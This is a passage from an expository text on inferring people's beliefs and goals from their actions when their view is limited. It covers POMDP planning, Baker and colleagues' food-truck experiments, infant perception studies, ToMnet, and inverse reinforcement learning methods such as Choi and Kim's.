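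Someone can also lose confidence in a memory without forgetting anything, because things move. Suppose a knife is always in one of two drawers, and at each step there is a probability m that somebody moves it to the other. If she sees it in the left drawer and then looks away, the prediction part of the filter gives her this belief that it is still there after n steps:

0.5 + 0.5 · (1 − 2m)ⁿ

With m = 0.02, the filter gives her a belief of 0.83 after 10 steps and 0.60 after 40. A store that expires after 40 steps would keep her certain until then and leave her with no idea afterwards. At step 30, she would check the drawer before relying on it under the filter, but not under the store.

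### Going somewhere just to look

Someone with a limited view may make a detour just to find something out, as when a walker crosses the road to read a street sign. In an example from Baker and colleagues, a wall has a window that a person can see through but not walk through. Their model predicts that the person will go to the window first if it is close enough.

Suppose a bakery is in one of two side streets, with equal probability, five steps from where the woman stands. Each street bends, so she can't see the bakery until she reaches it. One step ahead of her is a window that overlooks the left street. Bread is worth 10 units to her, and each step subtracts 1. If she goes to the window, looks, comes back and takes the correct street, she walks seven steps and ends up with 3 units. If she picks a street and follows it to the end, she walks five steps if she guessed right and fifteen if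 she guessed wrong, so on average she ends up with 0.

A popular shortcut for planning under uncertainty, called QMDP, gets this case wrong. It calculates what each action would be worth if she knew the state, and averages the results using her belief:

Q(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) · Q(s, a)

The shortcut charges her for uncertainty about the next step only, as if all would become clear straight after it.

| Her first step | Value if the bakery is on the left | Value if it is on the right | QMDP average | True value |
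|---|---|---|---|---|
| Into the left street | 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Into the right street | 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| To the window | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The true value of a step into either street is 1, because the best she can do after that is turn round and go to the window. Going to the window has the lowest QMDP average, because someone who already knows where the bakery is gains nothing by looking. With softmax choice and β = 1, she goes to the window 79% of the time, while QMDP predicts 16%. A learner that relies on QMDP would therefore misread her detour much as a full-view learner would.

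QMDP is less of a problem when looking for an object and getting it require going to the same place. Ying and colleagues use it to model a player who has to walk to a box to find out whether it holds a key, and would have to walk there anyway to get the key. Their model's judgements of statements about the player's beliefs still correlated highly with people's.

Looking takes steps, so it isn't always worthwhile. If the window were three steps away, the detour would bring her total to eleven steps, one more than the average for guessing, and she should ignore it. People do seem to weigh the benefits of looking against its drawbacks. *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026) studied when people choose to watch others and when they explore for themselves. A model that weighed the likely benefit of watching against its drawbacks matched their choices closely.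 A version without that weighing, which still reasoned about other people's minds, watched too often.

None of these planners needs a separate desire for information. Baker and colleagues point out that information-seeking emerges from the desire to reach the goal, although people often describe it as a goal of its own ("he went to see which truck was there"). Fu and colleagues instead give their simulated cook a rule for looking. If the cook last saw the robot carrying an item it needs, it goes to find out where the robot put the item. Such a rule takes almost no computation, but it covers only the situations its designers thought of.

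### What planning costs

Planning properly from beliefs takes a lot of computation because a plan must specify an action after every possible sequence of observations. Suppose the woman has five actions (moving in one of four directions or waiting), and each action leads to one of two observations. A three-step plan contains 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 decisions, so there are 5⁷ = 78,125 such plans. A four-step plan contains 15 decisions, so there are about 30 billion. Baker and colleagues accept that finding the best plan is intractable in general.

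A learner has to solve a separate POMDP for each reward function it tries. Baker and colleagues' 2011 model allowed seven levels of liking for each of three food trucks, which meant solving 343 POMDPs. The learner also has to consider what the demonstrator might have believed at the start. Ying and colleagues build the possible starting beliefs by dividing probability into a fixed number of equal portions and distributing them among the possible states. With three portions, four states give 20 starting beliefs and ten states give 220.

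One saving comes from leaving out of the belief whatever the demonstrator always knows. In Baker and colleagues' 2017 model, people know where they are standing, so their beliefs cover only the trucks. The rest of the saving comes from approximation:

- Grid-based solvers calculate values for a regular grid of beliefs and estimate the values in between.
- Point-based solvers work out good plans for a sample of beliefs and reuse them for similar ones. This works because the value of any fixed plan is simply its average over the states, weighted by the belief.
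- Monte Carlo solvers start from the current belief only. They draw possible states from it, simulate what might happen next, and choose the action with the best average result.

Baker and colleagues used a grid-based solver for one experiment and a point-based solver for another, and note that newer solvers can handle problems with millions of states. Unlike QMDP, all of these methods can account for the benefit of looking, provided they plan far enough ahead for the information to be useful.

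### Learning the forward model from examples

A designer can train a neural network to predict what people do instead of writing down how they see, believe and plan. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) tried this with simulated agents in small grid mazes. Each agent's goal was one of four objects, but it had to reach another location first. Some agents were blind, some saw a five-by-five window of squares but had no memory, and some had both the window and a memory. The network, ToMnet, received the whole maze as input. One part of it condensed an agent's past episodes into a short list of numbers, another did the same for the current episode, and a third used both to predict what the agent would do next.

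ToMnet was not given the type of each agent it observed, but it correctly predicted how new agents of each type would behave. It predicted that blind agents would walk until they hit a wall, and that agents with sight and memory would explore. It also separated the agents without memory into two groups that the researchers hadn't known about, one that followed walls on the left and one that followed them on the right.

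To test for false beliefs, the researchers sometimes made the objects swap places when an agent reached the first location. An agent that couldn't see the swap would go back to where it had last seen its favourite object. ToMnet predicted this even though its own input included the swap and it had no explicit observation model. When the agents' windows ranged from three by three to nine by nine squares, it estimated from past behaviour how far each one could see. But it didn't learn a sharp boundary between what an agent could and couldn't see, and it overestimated the effect of swaps well out of sight. It also barely distinguished seven-by-seven agents from nine-by-nine ones, because their past behaviour was much the same.

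Researchers have since disagreed about how much such networks understand. *Memory-Augmented Theory of Mind Network* (2023) added a memory for tests that require the network to recall how an area looked when the agent was last there. A paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) attributed the success of a variant called ToMnet-N on false-belief tests mainly to patterns in its training data, about 10% of which were false-belief scenarios. That explanation fits the original network less well, because Rabinowitz and colleagues got similar results when they left all swaps out of the training data. The workshop paper's other criticism, that these networks need millions of training examples, is harder to answer.

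A network that predicts an agent's actions doesn't necessarily output the agent's beliefs. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained ToMnet to predict beliefs too, using the agents' own reports of them, and acknowledged that people don't supply such reports so freely. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, made beliefs and desires explicit parts of the network. Their simulated pedestrians walk to one of 24 places, some of which they wrongly believe are closed. The network estimates each pedestrian's preferences and beliefs from past walks, and has to predict the destination from those estimates and the current walk so far. A user can therefore edit a belief, for example by marking a café as closed, and see the prediction change.

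Halfway through a walk, the network predicted the correct destination 36% of the time, and a Bayesian model with built-in knowledge that pedestrians take nearly the shortest route did so 35% of the time. Once the whole walk was visible, the Bayesian model reached 93% and the network only 56%. The network's inferences about pedestrians' beliefs were less convincing, with an F1 score (which penalizes both misses and false alarms) of 33% on the places that pedestrians wrongly thought were closed. Removing beliefs from the network changed its accuracy at predicting destinations by less than one percentage point, so accurate predictions are not evidence that the beliefs it infers are right.

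The pedestrians' beliefs also stay fixed throughout a walk and don't depend on what the pedestrians can see. Someone who believes the café is closed still believes it after walking past and seeing people inside. The user can edit the belief by hand but can't use the model to predict what the pedestrian would believe if the fog lifted.

With an explicit observation model, the learner can answer that question by changing L, keeping the reward function fixed, and repeating the steps. With a network like ToMnet, this is possible only if sight and preference end up in separate parts of its description of the agent. They did in one experiment, after Rabinowitz and colleagues added a penalty that kept the description compact, but this separation isn't guaranteed, and the numbers that represent sight aren't in degrees or metres. A network is valuable when nobody knows the right formula for the observation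 model, because the designer doesn't have to specify one. Networks can also learn habits, such as wall-following, that a designer wouldn't have thought to include.

General-purpose AI models also have to work without a formula when asked what another person can see. *SpatialToM* (2026) is a benchmark that includes a test of this ability. The model gets an image from one agent's viewpoint and has to pick out which of four objects a second agent can see, taking into account where the second agent is, which way it faces and what blocks its view.

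The two approaches can also be combined. Baker and colleagues suggest training a deep network to approximate the inferences of an explicit model, which would avoid most of the planning computation each time the learner watches someone new. The designer would still have to choose an observation model to train the network on, and the network would reproduce its mistakes.

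## How people infer what others saw

Baker and colleagues built their 2017 model to predict what ordinary people conclude when they watch someone act. Their main example is a hungry student on a campus that three food trucks visit: one Korean, one Lebanese and one Mexican. There are only two parking spots, so at least one truck is always missing. When the student leaves his office, he can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck in the far spot, and goes back to the Korean one.

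People who watched this as a short animation judged that he liked Mexican food most, Korean next and Lebanese least. They also judged that he had set out thinking the Mexican truck was probably behind the building, even though no Mexican truck appears in the scene.

### Wanting a truck that isn't there

To reproduce this judgement, the model takes the three steps from scene to action, adds a prior and applies Bayes' rule:

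P(beliefs, desires, percept, scene | action) ∝ P(action | new belief, desires) · P(new belief | percept, old belief) · P(percept | scene) · P(old belief, desires, scene)

To extend this from one action to a whole walk, the model updates the student's belief at every step and multiplies the probabilities of his actions.

A small version of the scene shows why the learner has to infer beliefs and desires together. The student stands beside the Korean truck. He would see the far spot after three more steps and reach it after a fourth. His favourite food is worth 20 units to him, and each step subtracts 1. If his favourite is Mexican or Lebanese, Korean food is worth 10 and the third kind is worth nothing. If his favourite is Korean, the other two are worth 10 each. He gives either the Mexican truck a 0.8 probability of being in the far spot and the Lebanese truck 0.1, or the reverse. He gives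 the remaining 0.1 to the spot being empty.

If he wants Mexican food and expects to find it, stopping at the Korean truck is worth 10, and going to look is worth 0.8 × (20 − 4) + 0.2 × (10 − 6) = 13.6. The learner starts with six equally likely combinations of favourite and expectation, and β is 1:

| Favourite | Expects in the far spot | Walks past the Korean truck | Turns back from the Lebanese truck | Product |
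|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican | Mexican | 0.9734 | 0.9997 | 0.9731 |
| Mexican | Lebanese | 0.0082 | 0.9997 | 0.0082 |
| Lebanese | Mexican | 0.0082 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| Lebanese | Lebanese | 0.9734 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| Korean | Mexican | 0.0025 | 0.9997 | 0.0025 |
| Korean | Lebanese | 0.0025 | 0.9997 | 0.0025 |

When the demonstrator has only walked past the Korean truck, the learner is nearly sure that he expects to find his favourite truck behind the building, but can't tell which truck that is. When he turns back, the probability that the Mexican truck is his favourite rises from 0.50 to 0.99, and so does the probability that he had expected to find it there. Turning back shows the learner which truck he wanted, and only an expectation of finding that truck explains why he went to look.

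A full-view learner assumes he knew all along that the Lebanese truck was there and the Mexican one wasn't. On that assumption, his walk was a mistake whether he prefers Mexican or Korean food, and the learner gives each preference a probability of about 0.50. Someone who knows a truck is away has no reason to go looking for it, however much he likes it, so an observer can't infer from his behaviour how much he likes it.

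### Two experiments with lunch

In Baker and colleagues' first experiment, 16 participants watched animations that varied in the shape of the buildings, the trucks present, the student's starting point and his route. They rated how much he liked each truck and what he had thought was in the far spot before he set out. The analysis covered 73 scenarios and excluded five others in which the student's route made no sense under any combination of beliefs and desires.

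The ratings made sense given what happened in each story. When the student found the far spot empty and came back, participants couldn't tell whether he had hoped for the Lebanese or the Mexican truck. Some animations stopped just as he paused where the far spot came into view. If a truck was parked in that spot, participants took the pause as weak evidence that it wasn't the truck he wanted.

In the second experiment, participants were not shown which food was sold where. A person looked for lunch among three carts, in the north, west and east of a building. One cart sold Afghani food, one Burmese and one Colombian. The 176 participants knew that he liked Afghani best and Colombian least, that the Afghani and Burmese carts might be closed, and that he would search until he found the open cart he liked best. They saw only his path, and rated how likely each of the six possible arrangements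 of the carts was.

In one of the 19 paths, he starts where he can see the north cart, walks far enough to see the west cart, then returns and eats at the north one. If he makes no slips, only one arrangement is possible:

- The north cart isn't Afghani. If it had been open he would have eaten there at once, and if it had been closed he couldn't have eaten there at all.
- It isn't Colombian either, because then the east cart would be one he likes better, and he would have gone to check whether it was open. So it is Burmese.
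- The Afghani cart isn't in the east, or he would have gone on to look for it. So it is in the west, and closed.

Participants overwhelmingly chose this arrangement, and so did the model.

Baker and colleagues compared their model with three others. One makes the full-view assumption. In another, walking costs the person nothing. The third is a rule that leaves out mental states altogether and predicts ratings from cues such as movement towards a truck. The table gives each one's correlation with participants' average ratings:

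| | Desires (experiment 1) | Beliefs (experiment 1) | Cart positions (experiment 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited view (the main model) | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Full view | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Free walking | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion cues | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The full-view version fails on beliefs because it can only predict that the student believed the truth. It does moderately well on desires because people often walk towards what they like. In the second experiment it fitted best with a β of 0.25, compared with 1.5 for the main model, so it treated much of the searching as random errors.

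The motion-cue rule is harder to dismiss because it matched the belief ratings about as well as the main model did. We therefore can't conclude from those ratings alone that people reason about what the student could see. People may simply have learned that someone who heads for a place expects to find something there. However, the rule did much worse on desires and cart positions. Baker and colleagues also had to fit it separately to each experiment, with 10 weights in the first and 48 in the second, whereas they fitted only β for the main model.

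The 0.91 correlation for desires is also weaker evidence for the model than it seems. The 73 scenarios fall into seven types, such as going straight to the near truck or turning back from the far one, and participants' desire ratings hardly varied within a type. The small differences within types had no reliable relation to the model's predictions (a partial correlation of 0.07). Belief ratings did change with the layout of the buildings, and the model predicted some of that change (0.28). A further doubt comes from Baker and colleagues' 2011 paper, which describes an experiment with the same design and number of participants. When questioned afterwards, many participants seemed to have been confused by the animations that stopped midway.

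Neither experiment tested whether people can infer an observation model, that is, how far or how widely someone can see. The main model used a fixed rule that a person sees whatever is in a clear line of sight in any direction. In the first experiment, the instructions explained this rule to participants, and the animations showed what the student could see at each step. In the second, participants couldn't see the carts, so they had to infer what the person saw, but they didn't have to infer the rule that determined what he could see.

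High correlations also show only that the model's inferences match people's judgements, which may be wrong. The researchers designed the routes themselves, so there was no real student whose thoughts could be used to check those judgements. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that people may expect others to be more rational than they really are, in which case a model could accurately predict mistaken judgements.

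### Infants and objects that someone can't see

The adults in these experiments had read instructions about who could see what. Developmental psychologists have tested whether infants take sight into account without such instructions. Their usual method, which Amanda Woodward developed, relies on infants looking longer at events they don't expect. *Infants’ Understanding of Object-Directed Action* describes the original study, in which 6- and 9-month-olds watched a hand repeatedly reach for one of two objects until they lost interest. The experimenters then swapped the objects. The infants looked longer when the hand reached to the old place for the other object than when it reached to the new place for the first object. They seem to have taken the earlier reaches as aimed at the first object.

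Reaching for one object shows a preference for it over another only if the person knows about both. Luo and Baillargeon (2007) tested whether 12.5-month-olds take this into account. A woman repeatedly reached for one object while a second, visible to the infants, stood behind a screen. The infants treated her reaches as showing a preference when the screen was transparent, but not when it was opaque. They also did so when she had put the second object behind the opaque screen herself. She couldn't see the object but knew it was there, so the infants were apparently keeping track of what she knew as well as what she could see.

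*Recognizing the role of perception in action at 6 months* (Luo and Johnson, 2009) found that much younger infants make the same distinction. In the first experiment, a large screen hid the other object from the person who was reaching, and in the second, she sat with her back to it. The infants treated her reaches as evidence of a preference only when she could detect both objects. A learner making the full-view assumption would have inferred a preference every time.

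The two experiments test different parts of an observation model. A screen blocks the line of sight, while turning away changes the direction the person faces. Baker and colleagues' model includes only line of sight, so unlike the 6-month-olds, it would treat an object behind the woman's back as visible to her.

Psychologists disagree about how much looking times can reveal. *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes* raises the possibility that looking times make infants seem more knowledgeable than they are. In that study, 9-month-olds watched an agent approach one of two objects and spent more time looking at that object than at the other. The other object was therefore less familiar to them, and its novelty alone could have held their attention later. Novelty by itself doesn't explain Luo and Johnson's results, because it should have had the same effect whether or not the woman could see the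 second object. But a screen or a turned back also changes what infants see, and might have changed where they looked.

The same disagreement affects studies of false belief. *Interest contagion in violation-of-expectation-based false-belief tasks* describes the best-known one, in which a toy moved to a new hiding place while an actor was away. When she came back, 15-month-olds looked longer if she searched the new place than if she searched where she had left the toy. *Infants Generalize Beliefs Across Individuals* lists several simpler explanations for such results. Infants might respond to unfamiliar combinations of colours, shapes and movements, or they might attribute one person's belief to everybody. They might also follow the rule that people look for a thing where they last saw it, and apply it to whoever is searching. An infant using that rule would still have to register that somebody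 had seen the object, but not who.

Infants may also fail to distinguish their own view from another person's. According to *An initial but receding altercentric bias in preverbal infants' memory*, when 8-month-olds and another person have different views of where an object is, the other person's view can bias the infants' memory. An infant with this bias could correctly predict where the other person will search without representing that person's belief as different from its own.

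### Reaching the answer quickly

Adults understand at once why the student turned back, but calculating the inference exactly is slow. Ying and colleagues modelled a player searching boxes for keys. Their program had to evaluate up to 5,940 combinations of goal, scene and belief, and could take around 20 seconds for each of the player's actions.

Baker and colleagues suggest how a person could interpret the student's walk in the food truck example without going through every combination. The person could first assume that the student had no particular expectation about the far spot and work out his tastes from the whole walk, then use those tastes to work out what he must have expected. The two conclusions still depend on each other, as they do in the exact calculation.

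Another shortcut is to start with a simple model of what someone knows and replace it when it stops working. Pöppel and Kopp (2019), in *Satisficing Mentalizing*, tested this on the movements of people steering a figure through mazes. Some players saw the whole maze and a single exit, while others saw four possible exits and learned the colour of each only when it came into their line of sight. A model that considered all the possible mental states at once soon required too much computation to solve exactly, and wasn't necessarily accurate. Switching between simpler models took less computation and predicted the players' moves better.

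Simple models of other people's knowledge also lead to mistakes. Pöppel and Kopp cite the psychologist Boaz Keysar, who found that people in conversation often project their own view onto the other person, partly because taking someone else's perspective strains working memory. An adult who can see both food trucks might therefore forget that the student can't, and make the full-view error.

*Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reduced the computation for a harder problem, in which the learner sees a single snapshot of someone and doesn't know where they came from. An earlier method simulated complete walks from possible starting points to each possible goal and kept those that passed through the place in the snapshot. Most walks missed it, and on a seven-by-seven grid the method used over 300,000 per goal.

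Chandra and colleagues instead start from the place shown in the snapshot. They extend the walk forwards to the goal and backwards to a possible start, so every simulated walk passes through that place. Programs that draw realistic 3D scenes similarly trace light backwards from the camera, because most of the light leaving a lamp never reaches the camera. They weight each simulated walk by how likely the person was to take it, divided by the walk's length, because a snapshot taken at a random moment of a long walk is less likely to show any particular place.

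With this method, 10 walks per goal were enough for inferences of comparable quality on the small grid, but harder problems need more. Chandra and colleagues measured the distance between the probabilities from 10 walks and those from 1,000, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. The distance was about 0.03 for the grid with two entrances, but 0.36 for a task in which the learner sees half-stacked letter blocks and guesses which word somebody was spelling. With 10 walks, the earlier method scored 0.06 on the grid and 0.99 on the block task.

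Chandra and colleagues also applied the method to the food trucks. When the snapshot shows the student walking south beside the building, back towards the Korean truck, the program infers that he has seen the Lebanese truck and likes Mexican food best. When it shows him walking north, the program favours the explanation that he doesn't yet know what is behind the building and may like Korean food least. They compared the method with people's judgements on three other tasks but not this one, so their study doesn't show whether people draw the same conclusions from one picture of the student. The method still involves planning, since the program must work out what a person with a given goal would do at each place. But where the task is just to reach a goal, it plans only for places that become relevant to its simulated walks, and reuses much of that work from one place to the next.

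### Judging statements about what someone believes

People often put these inferences into words, as in "she thinks the key might be in box 3". Ying and colleagues extended inverse planning to such sentences. They had 42 people watch a player search a maze for keys, which might be in any of two or three closed boxes. These people wrote down what the player seemed to believe at the end and at the start. About 200 other people then rated how likely some of these statements were to be true.

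A small language model translates each statement into a claim about how probable the player thinks something is. "Believes" means a probability of at least 0.75, "might" at least 0.20 and "must" at least 0.95. An inverse-planning model infers which beliefs would explain the player's moves. Together, the two models score the statement.

In one maze, the player walks away from box 3, and both people and the model become more confident that she believes it is empty. She then opens box 2, finds nothing and walks back towards box 3. Confidence that she currently believes box 3 is empty falls. Confidence that she believed this at the start also falls, but less sharply. She might have been sure that box 3 was empty and changed her mind, or she might only have thought box 2 was the better choice.

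Across all the statements, the model's scores had a correlation of 0.76 with people's average ratings, compared with 0.10 for a version that assumed the player could see everything. A third version allowed for uncertainty but had the player head straight for the goal without planning to fetch keys first. Its correlation was 0.58 for statements about the player's current beliefs and 0.07 for statements about her initial ones. A learner evidently needs a good account of why someone searched where they did to work out what they believed before the search began.

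Ying and colleagues chose the probability thresholds to fit the same ratings that they used to test the model, which gives the model an advantage. But they report that it still did better than the alternatives when they deliberately chose unfavourable settings. About 70% of the time, the model gave a statement a higher score for the scene it described than for other scenes in the same maze.

The general-purpose language models in the comparison did less well. At best, OpenAI's GPT-4o reached a correlation of 0.52 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 0.23, with prompts that included pictures or video, a written account of the player's moves, and people's ratings of four other statements about the same scene. GPT-4o often gave high ratings to statements that people thought unlikely, and it was worse at judging the player's initial beliefs than her current ones.

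Both of these language models date from 2024. OpenAI and Google have since released several generations of far more capable models, so the scores don't show what current ones can do. The full-view version's poor result is more lasting, because it comes from an assumption about the player that a more capable model could make just as easily.

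## Learning the reward when the person's view is known

Given what a demonstrator can see, a learner can infer what she believed at each step and search for rewards that make her actions sensible under those beliefs.

### A robot that asked about the hidden buttons

*Using perspective taking to learn from ambiguous demonstrations* (Breazeal, Berlin and colleagues, 2006) describes an early robot that took its teacher's view into account, a humanoid called Leonardo. It represented each task as a goal, meaning a set of changes to objects, and kept several hypotheses about that goal rather than estimating a reward function.

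In their example, a teacher wants the robot to learn to turn all the buttons on. One red, one green and two blue buttons sit between them. The robot can see all four, but barriers hide the blue ones from the teacher. She presses the green button and considers the task finished, while the blue ones stay off. A learner making the full-view assumption would conclude she left them off on purpose.

The robot Leonardo keeps a second set of beliefs to represent the teacher's. It updates this set from its own cameras, but only with objects that lie inside a cone in front of her and aren't behind a known barrier. The second set has its own memory, so if a lit button goes behind a barrier and then switches off, the robot still represents her as believing that it is lit.

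The robot infers the goal twice, once from the teacher's beliefs and once from its own. After two demonstrations, the best hypothesis from the teacher's view is "turn on every button", and the best from the robot's view is "turn on the buttons we can both see". The robot then looks for objects that still need to be changed under the teacher's version of the goal, points to a hidden blue button and gives her a questioning look. It adopts her version if she says yes and keeps its own if she says no. In the example, she takes down the barrier and confirms that the goal includes the blue buttons.

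By taking the teacher's perspective, the robot learned only that it had something to ask about. It learned the goal from her answer. Breazeal and colleagues describe one worked scenario and don't compare the robot with one that lacked the second set of beliefs. They also point out that buttons have few features, so a few examples were enough. With more varied objects, more hypotheses would fit each demonstration, and the robot would probably need more examples or questions.

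### Rewards averaged over beliefs

Choi and Kim brought beliefs into IRL itself. Their learner has the demonstrator's whole POMDP except for the reward function, so it knows her observation model, her starting belief and the transition probabilities. Since she doesn't know the state, the learner scores each action by its average reward over the states she considers possible:

R(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) · R(s, a)

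One of their test problems, called Tiger, shows what this changes. A woman stands in front of two closed doors. One door, chosen with equal probability, has a tiger behind it, and the other has a prize worth 10 units. Opening the tiger's door subtracts 100. She can also listen, which subtracts 1 and identifies the tiger's door correctly with probability 0.85. The game restarts after she opens a door. Rewards at each step count 0.75 times as much as those at the step before.

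| What she has heard | Belief that the tiger is on the left | Average reward for opening the right-hand door | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | −45 | Listen |
| One growl on the left | 0.85 | −6.5 | Listen |
| Two growls on the left | 0.97 | 6.7 | Open the right-hand door |

A growl on the other side cancels one of these, so she listens until one side is two growls ahead.

Suppose the tiger is on the left and she listens twice before opening the right-hand door. The state was the same throughout, and in an MDP the best action depends only on the state. A full-view learner must therefore conclude that listening and opening are worth exactly the same to her, or that she made a mistake. Under the true reward function she would seem to play very badly, because someone who could see through the doors would collect 40 units over the whole series of games, while the best she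 can expect by listening is 1.93.

A learner that tracks her beliefs has no such difficulty. If it already knows that the prize is worth 10 and listening subtracts 1, it can infer that the tiger penalty is between about 34 and 164. With a smaller penalty she would open a door after one growl, and with a larger one she would keep listening until one side was three growls ahead. Her behaviour is optimal for any penalty in that range, so the learner can't narrow it further.

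### When the learner has the demonstrator's policy

In Choi and Kim's first case, the learner has the demonstrator's complete policy as a finite-state controller. This is a diagram in which each node specifies an action and has an arrow for each possible observation, leading to the next node. The Tiger policy needs five nodes, three for listening and one for opening each door. A practical example would be a telephone dialogue system whose rules experts wrote by hand without stating the trade-offs behind them.

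The reward function has to make this controller at least as good as every alternative. There are infinitely many alternatives and infinitely many beliefs at which to compare them, so Choi and Kim check only the beliefs that the demonstrator reaches, and they propose three ways to choose the alternatives:

- Change one node for a single step, giving it any action and any set of arrows, and then return to the original controller.
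- Build new nodes from every combination of an action and arrows into the old controller. A theorem about POMDPs guarantees that if a controller isn't optimal, some node of this kind improves it.
- Take existing nodes and redirect one arrow at a time. Another theorem, the witness theorem, shows that if a better node exists for some action, changing a single arrow is enough to reveal an improvement. Actions that the controller never uses still need the second method.

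For a controller with two nodes, two actions and two observations, the three methods give 16, 8 and 4 alternatives respectively. The difference is much larger in Heaven/Hell, a problem in which a traveller has to visit a priest to learn which of two places is heaven. The problem has only 20 states, but with 11 observations and an 18-node controller, the first method gives about 4.6 × 10¹⁵ alternatives and the second about 2.6 × 10¹⁴. The third gives 3,260, and it solved the problem in about six seconds.

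Each comparison is a linear inequality in the rewards, so Ng and Russell's linear programming method can choose among the reward functions that satisfy every inequality. It favours those with few non-zero rewards under which the demonstrator's policy beats the alternatives by a wide margin.

Choi and Kim then computed the best policy for each learned reward function and scored it with the true reward function. In four of the five test problems, this policy did as well as the demonstrator's. In the fifth, Rock Sample, a rover with a noisy sensor decides which rocks to collect. There, the learned policy scored 13.42 units less than the demonstrator's. As in the other problems, the demonstrator's policy was optimal for the learned reward function, but so was a policy that is much worse under the true reward function.

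A learner can score perfectly on this test without finding what the demonstrator wanted. In Heaven/Hell, the true reward comes from reaching heaven, but the learned function rewards moves along the demonstrator's route, which goes to the priest first. A traveller who already knew where heaven was would have no reason to visit the priest, yet this reward function could still send them there. The learner had the correct observation model but still treated visiting the priest as valuable in itself, because the way it chose among reward functions that fit the behaviour didn't take into account why people look for information.

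Scoring a reward function by how close its numbers are to the true ones would have been misleading in a different way. Choi and Kim compare two alternatives to the true rewards in Tiger. One lowers the prize from 10 to 5.68 and leads to exactly the same behaviour. The other changes the reward for listening from −1 to +3.05, a slightly smaller change, but its best policy earns only 1.02 instead of 1.93.

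### When the learner has only examples

In the second case, the learner has recordings of the demonstrator's actions and observations. It runs the Bayes filter on them to reconstruct her belief at each step. It assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s, a) = α · φ(s, a), and has to find the weights α. In Tiger, the features could be "listens", "opens the prize door" and "opens the tiger's door".

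The learner summarises behaviour by its feature expectations, which are the average totals of each feature, with later steps counting for less:

μ = E[Σₜ γᵗ · φ(bₜ, aₜ)], where φ(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) · φ(s, a)

Suppose she hears two growls on the left and then opens the right-hand door. The two listening steps add 1 + 0.75 = 1.75 to the count for "listens". Opening the door is her third step, so it counts for 0.75² = 0.5625. The learner splits this amount according to her belief, assigning 0.546 to the prize door and 0.017 to the tiger's door. If it used the true state instead, it would assign all 0.5625 to the door she actually opened.

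These two ways of counting give the same average over many recordings if her beliefs are accurate, so that when she is 97% sure, she is right 97% of the time. Counting by belief makes the estimate less noisy and works even if nobody recorded the true state. More importantly, Choi and Kim's learner compares her only with policies that someone with her hearing could follow, whereas the full-view learner compares her with someone who always opens the prize door.

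Their main method works like this:

1. Guess the weights and compute the best policy for someone with the demonstrator's view.
2. Calculate that policy's feature expectations.
3. Find the weights under which the demonstrator's total beats those of all the policies found so far by the widest margin.
4. Plan again with the new weights, and stop when no weights give her more than a tiny margin.

The learner keeps the weights whose best policy came closest to her feature expectations. Policies with similar feature expectations earn similar expected rewards under any weights of limited size, so the learned policy should do nearly as well as hers even if the weights are wrong. Choi and Kim also tested a version that replaces step 3 with a simpler geometric approximation, called projection, and another that compares the policies' values instead of their features.

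They gave each method 2,000 recordings. The table shows how the learned policies scored on the true rewards when there was a separate feature for every state and action:

| Problem | States | Demonstrator | Comparing values | Comparing features | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 2 | 1.93 | 1.79 | 1.93 | 1.93 |
| One-dimensional maze | 4 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Grid | 25 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
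| Heaven/Hell | 20 | 8.64 | 8.47 | 8.64 | 8.64 |
| Rock Sample | 129 | 21.11 | −26.42 | 17.83 | 19.05 |

Comparing values works badly in Rock Sample because very different weights can produce nearly equal values. With 11 features chosen to fit the true reward function, all three methods scored at least 20, so the results depend heavily on what the designer already knows about the task.

The demonstrator in all these tests was a planning program that followed the learner's model exactly. The results show that the algorithms can work when the observation model is right and the demonstrator plans almost perfectly, but not how well they would work with people.

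Solving a new POMDP in every round took most of the running time. Rock Sample has only 129 states, but the slowest method needed more than eight hours on it. The rewards the learner tries along the way tend to be more complicated than the true ones, which makes these intermediate problems harder to solve than ordinary planning problems.

### Noisy demonstrators and larger problems

Margin-based methods are a poor fit for people who make mistakes. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts a 2010 objection that these methods require the demonstration to clearly beat every alternative, even though real demonstrations are noisy and the features always leave out something the demonstrator cared about.

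Djeumou and colleagues drop the margin. They look for a policy that has the same feature expectations as the demonstrator, and if there are several, they take the one with the highest causal entropy, a measure of how random its actions are:

H = Σₜ γᵗ · E[−log P(aₜ | sₜ)]

Choosing the most random policy that matches the demonstrator avoids assuming anything about her that the data don't support. Randomness here is measured by causal entropy, in which the probability of each action depends only on what has happened up to then. The ordinary entropy of a whole sequence also involves what happens later, which makes it harder to maximise when actions have uncertain results. In an MDP, maximising causal entropy produces a form of softmax choice, so the model allows for occasional mistakes.

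The algorithm finds the weights iteratively. At each step, it computes the policy that maximizes reward and entropy together under the current weights, and compares that policy's feature expectations with the demonstrator's. It then lowers the weight on features the policy produces more of than she did and raises the weight on those it produces less of.

With a full view, computing that policy is a convex problem, which means that the search can't get stuck at a solution that is only the best among its neighbours. A limited view removes this guarantee. Let μ(s) here be the discounted number of times that the demonstrator is expected to visit state s, and ν(s, a) the number of times she takes action a there. Let O(z | s) be the probability of observing z in state s, and σ(a | z) the probability that she responds with a. These quantities have to satisfy

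ν(s, a) = μ(s) · Σ_z O(z | s) · σ(a | z)

The equation forces her to act the same way in any two states that look the same to her. But it multiplies two unknowns, μ and σ, which makes the problem non-convex.

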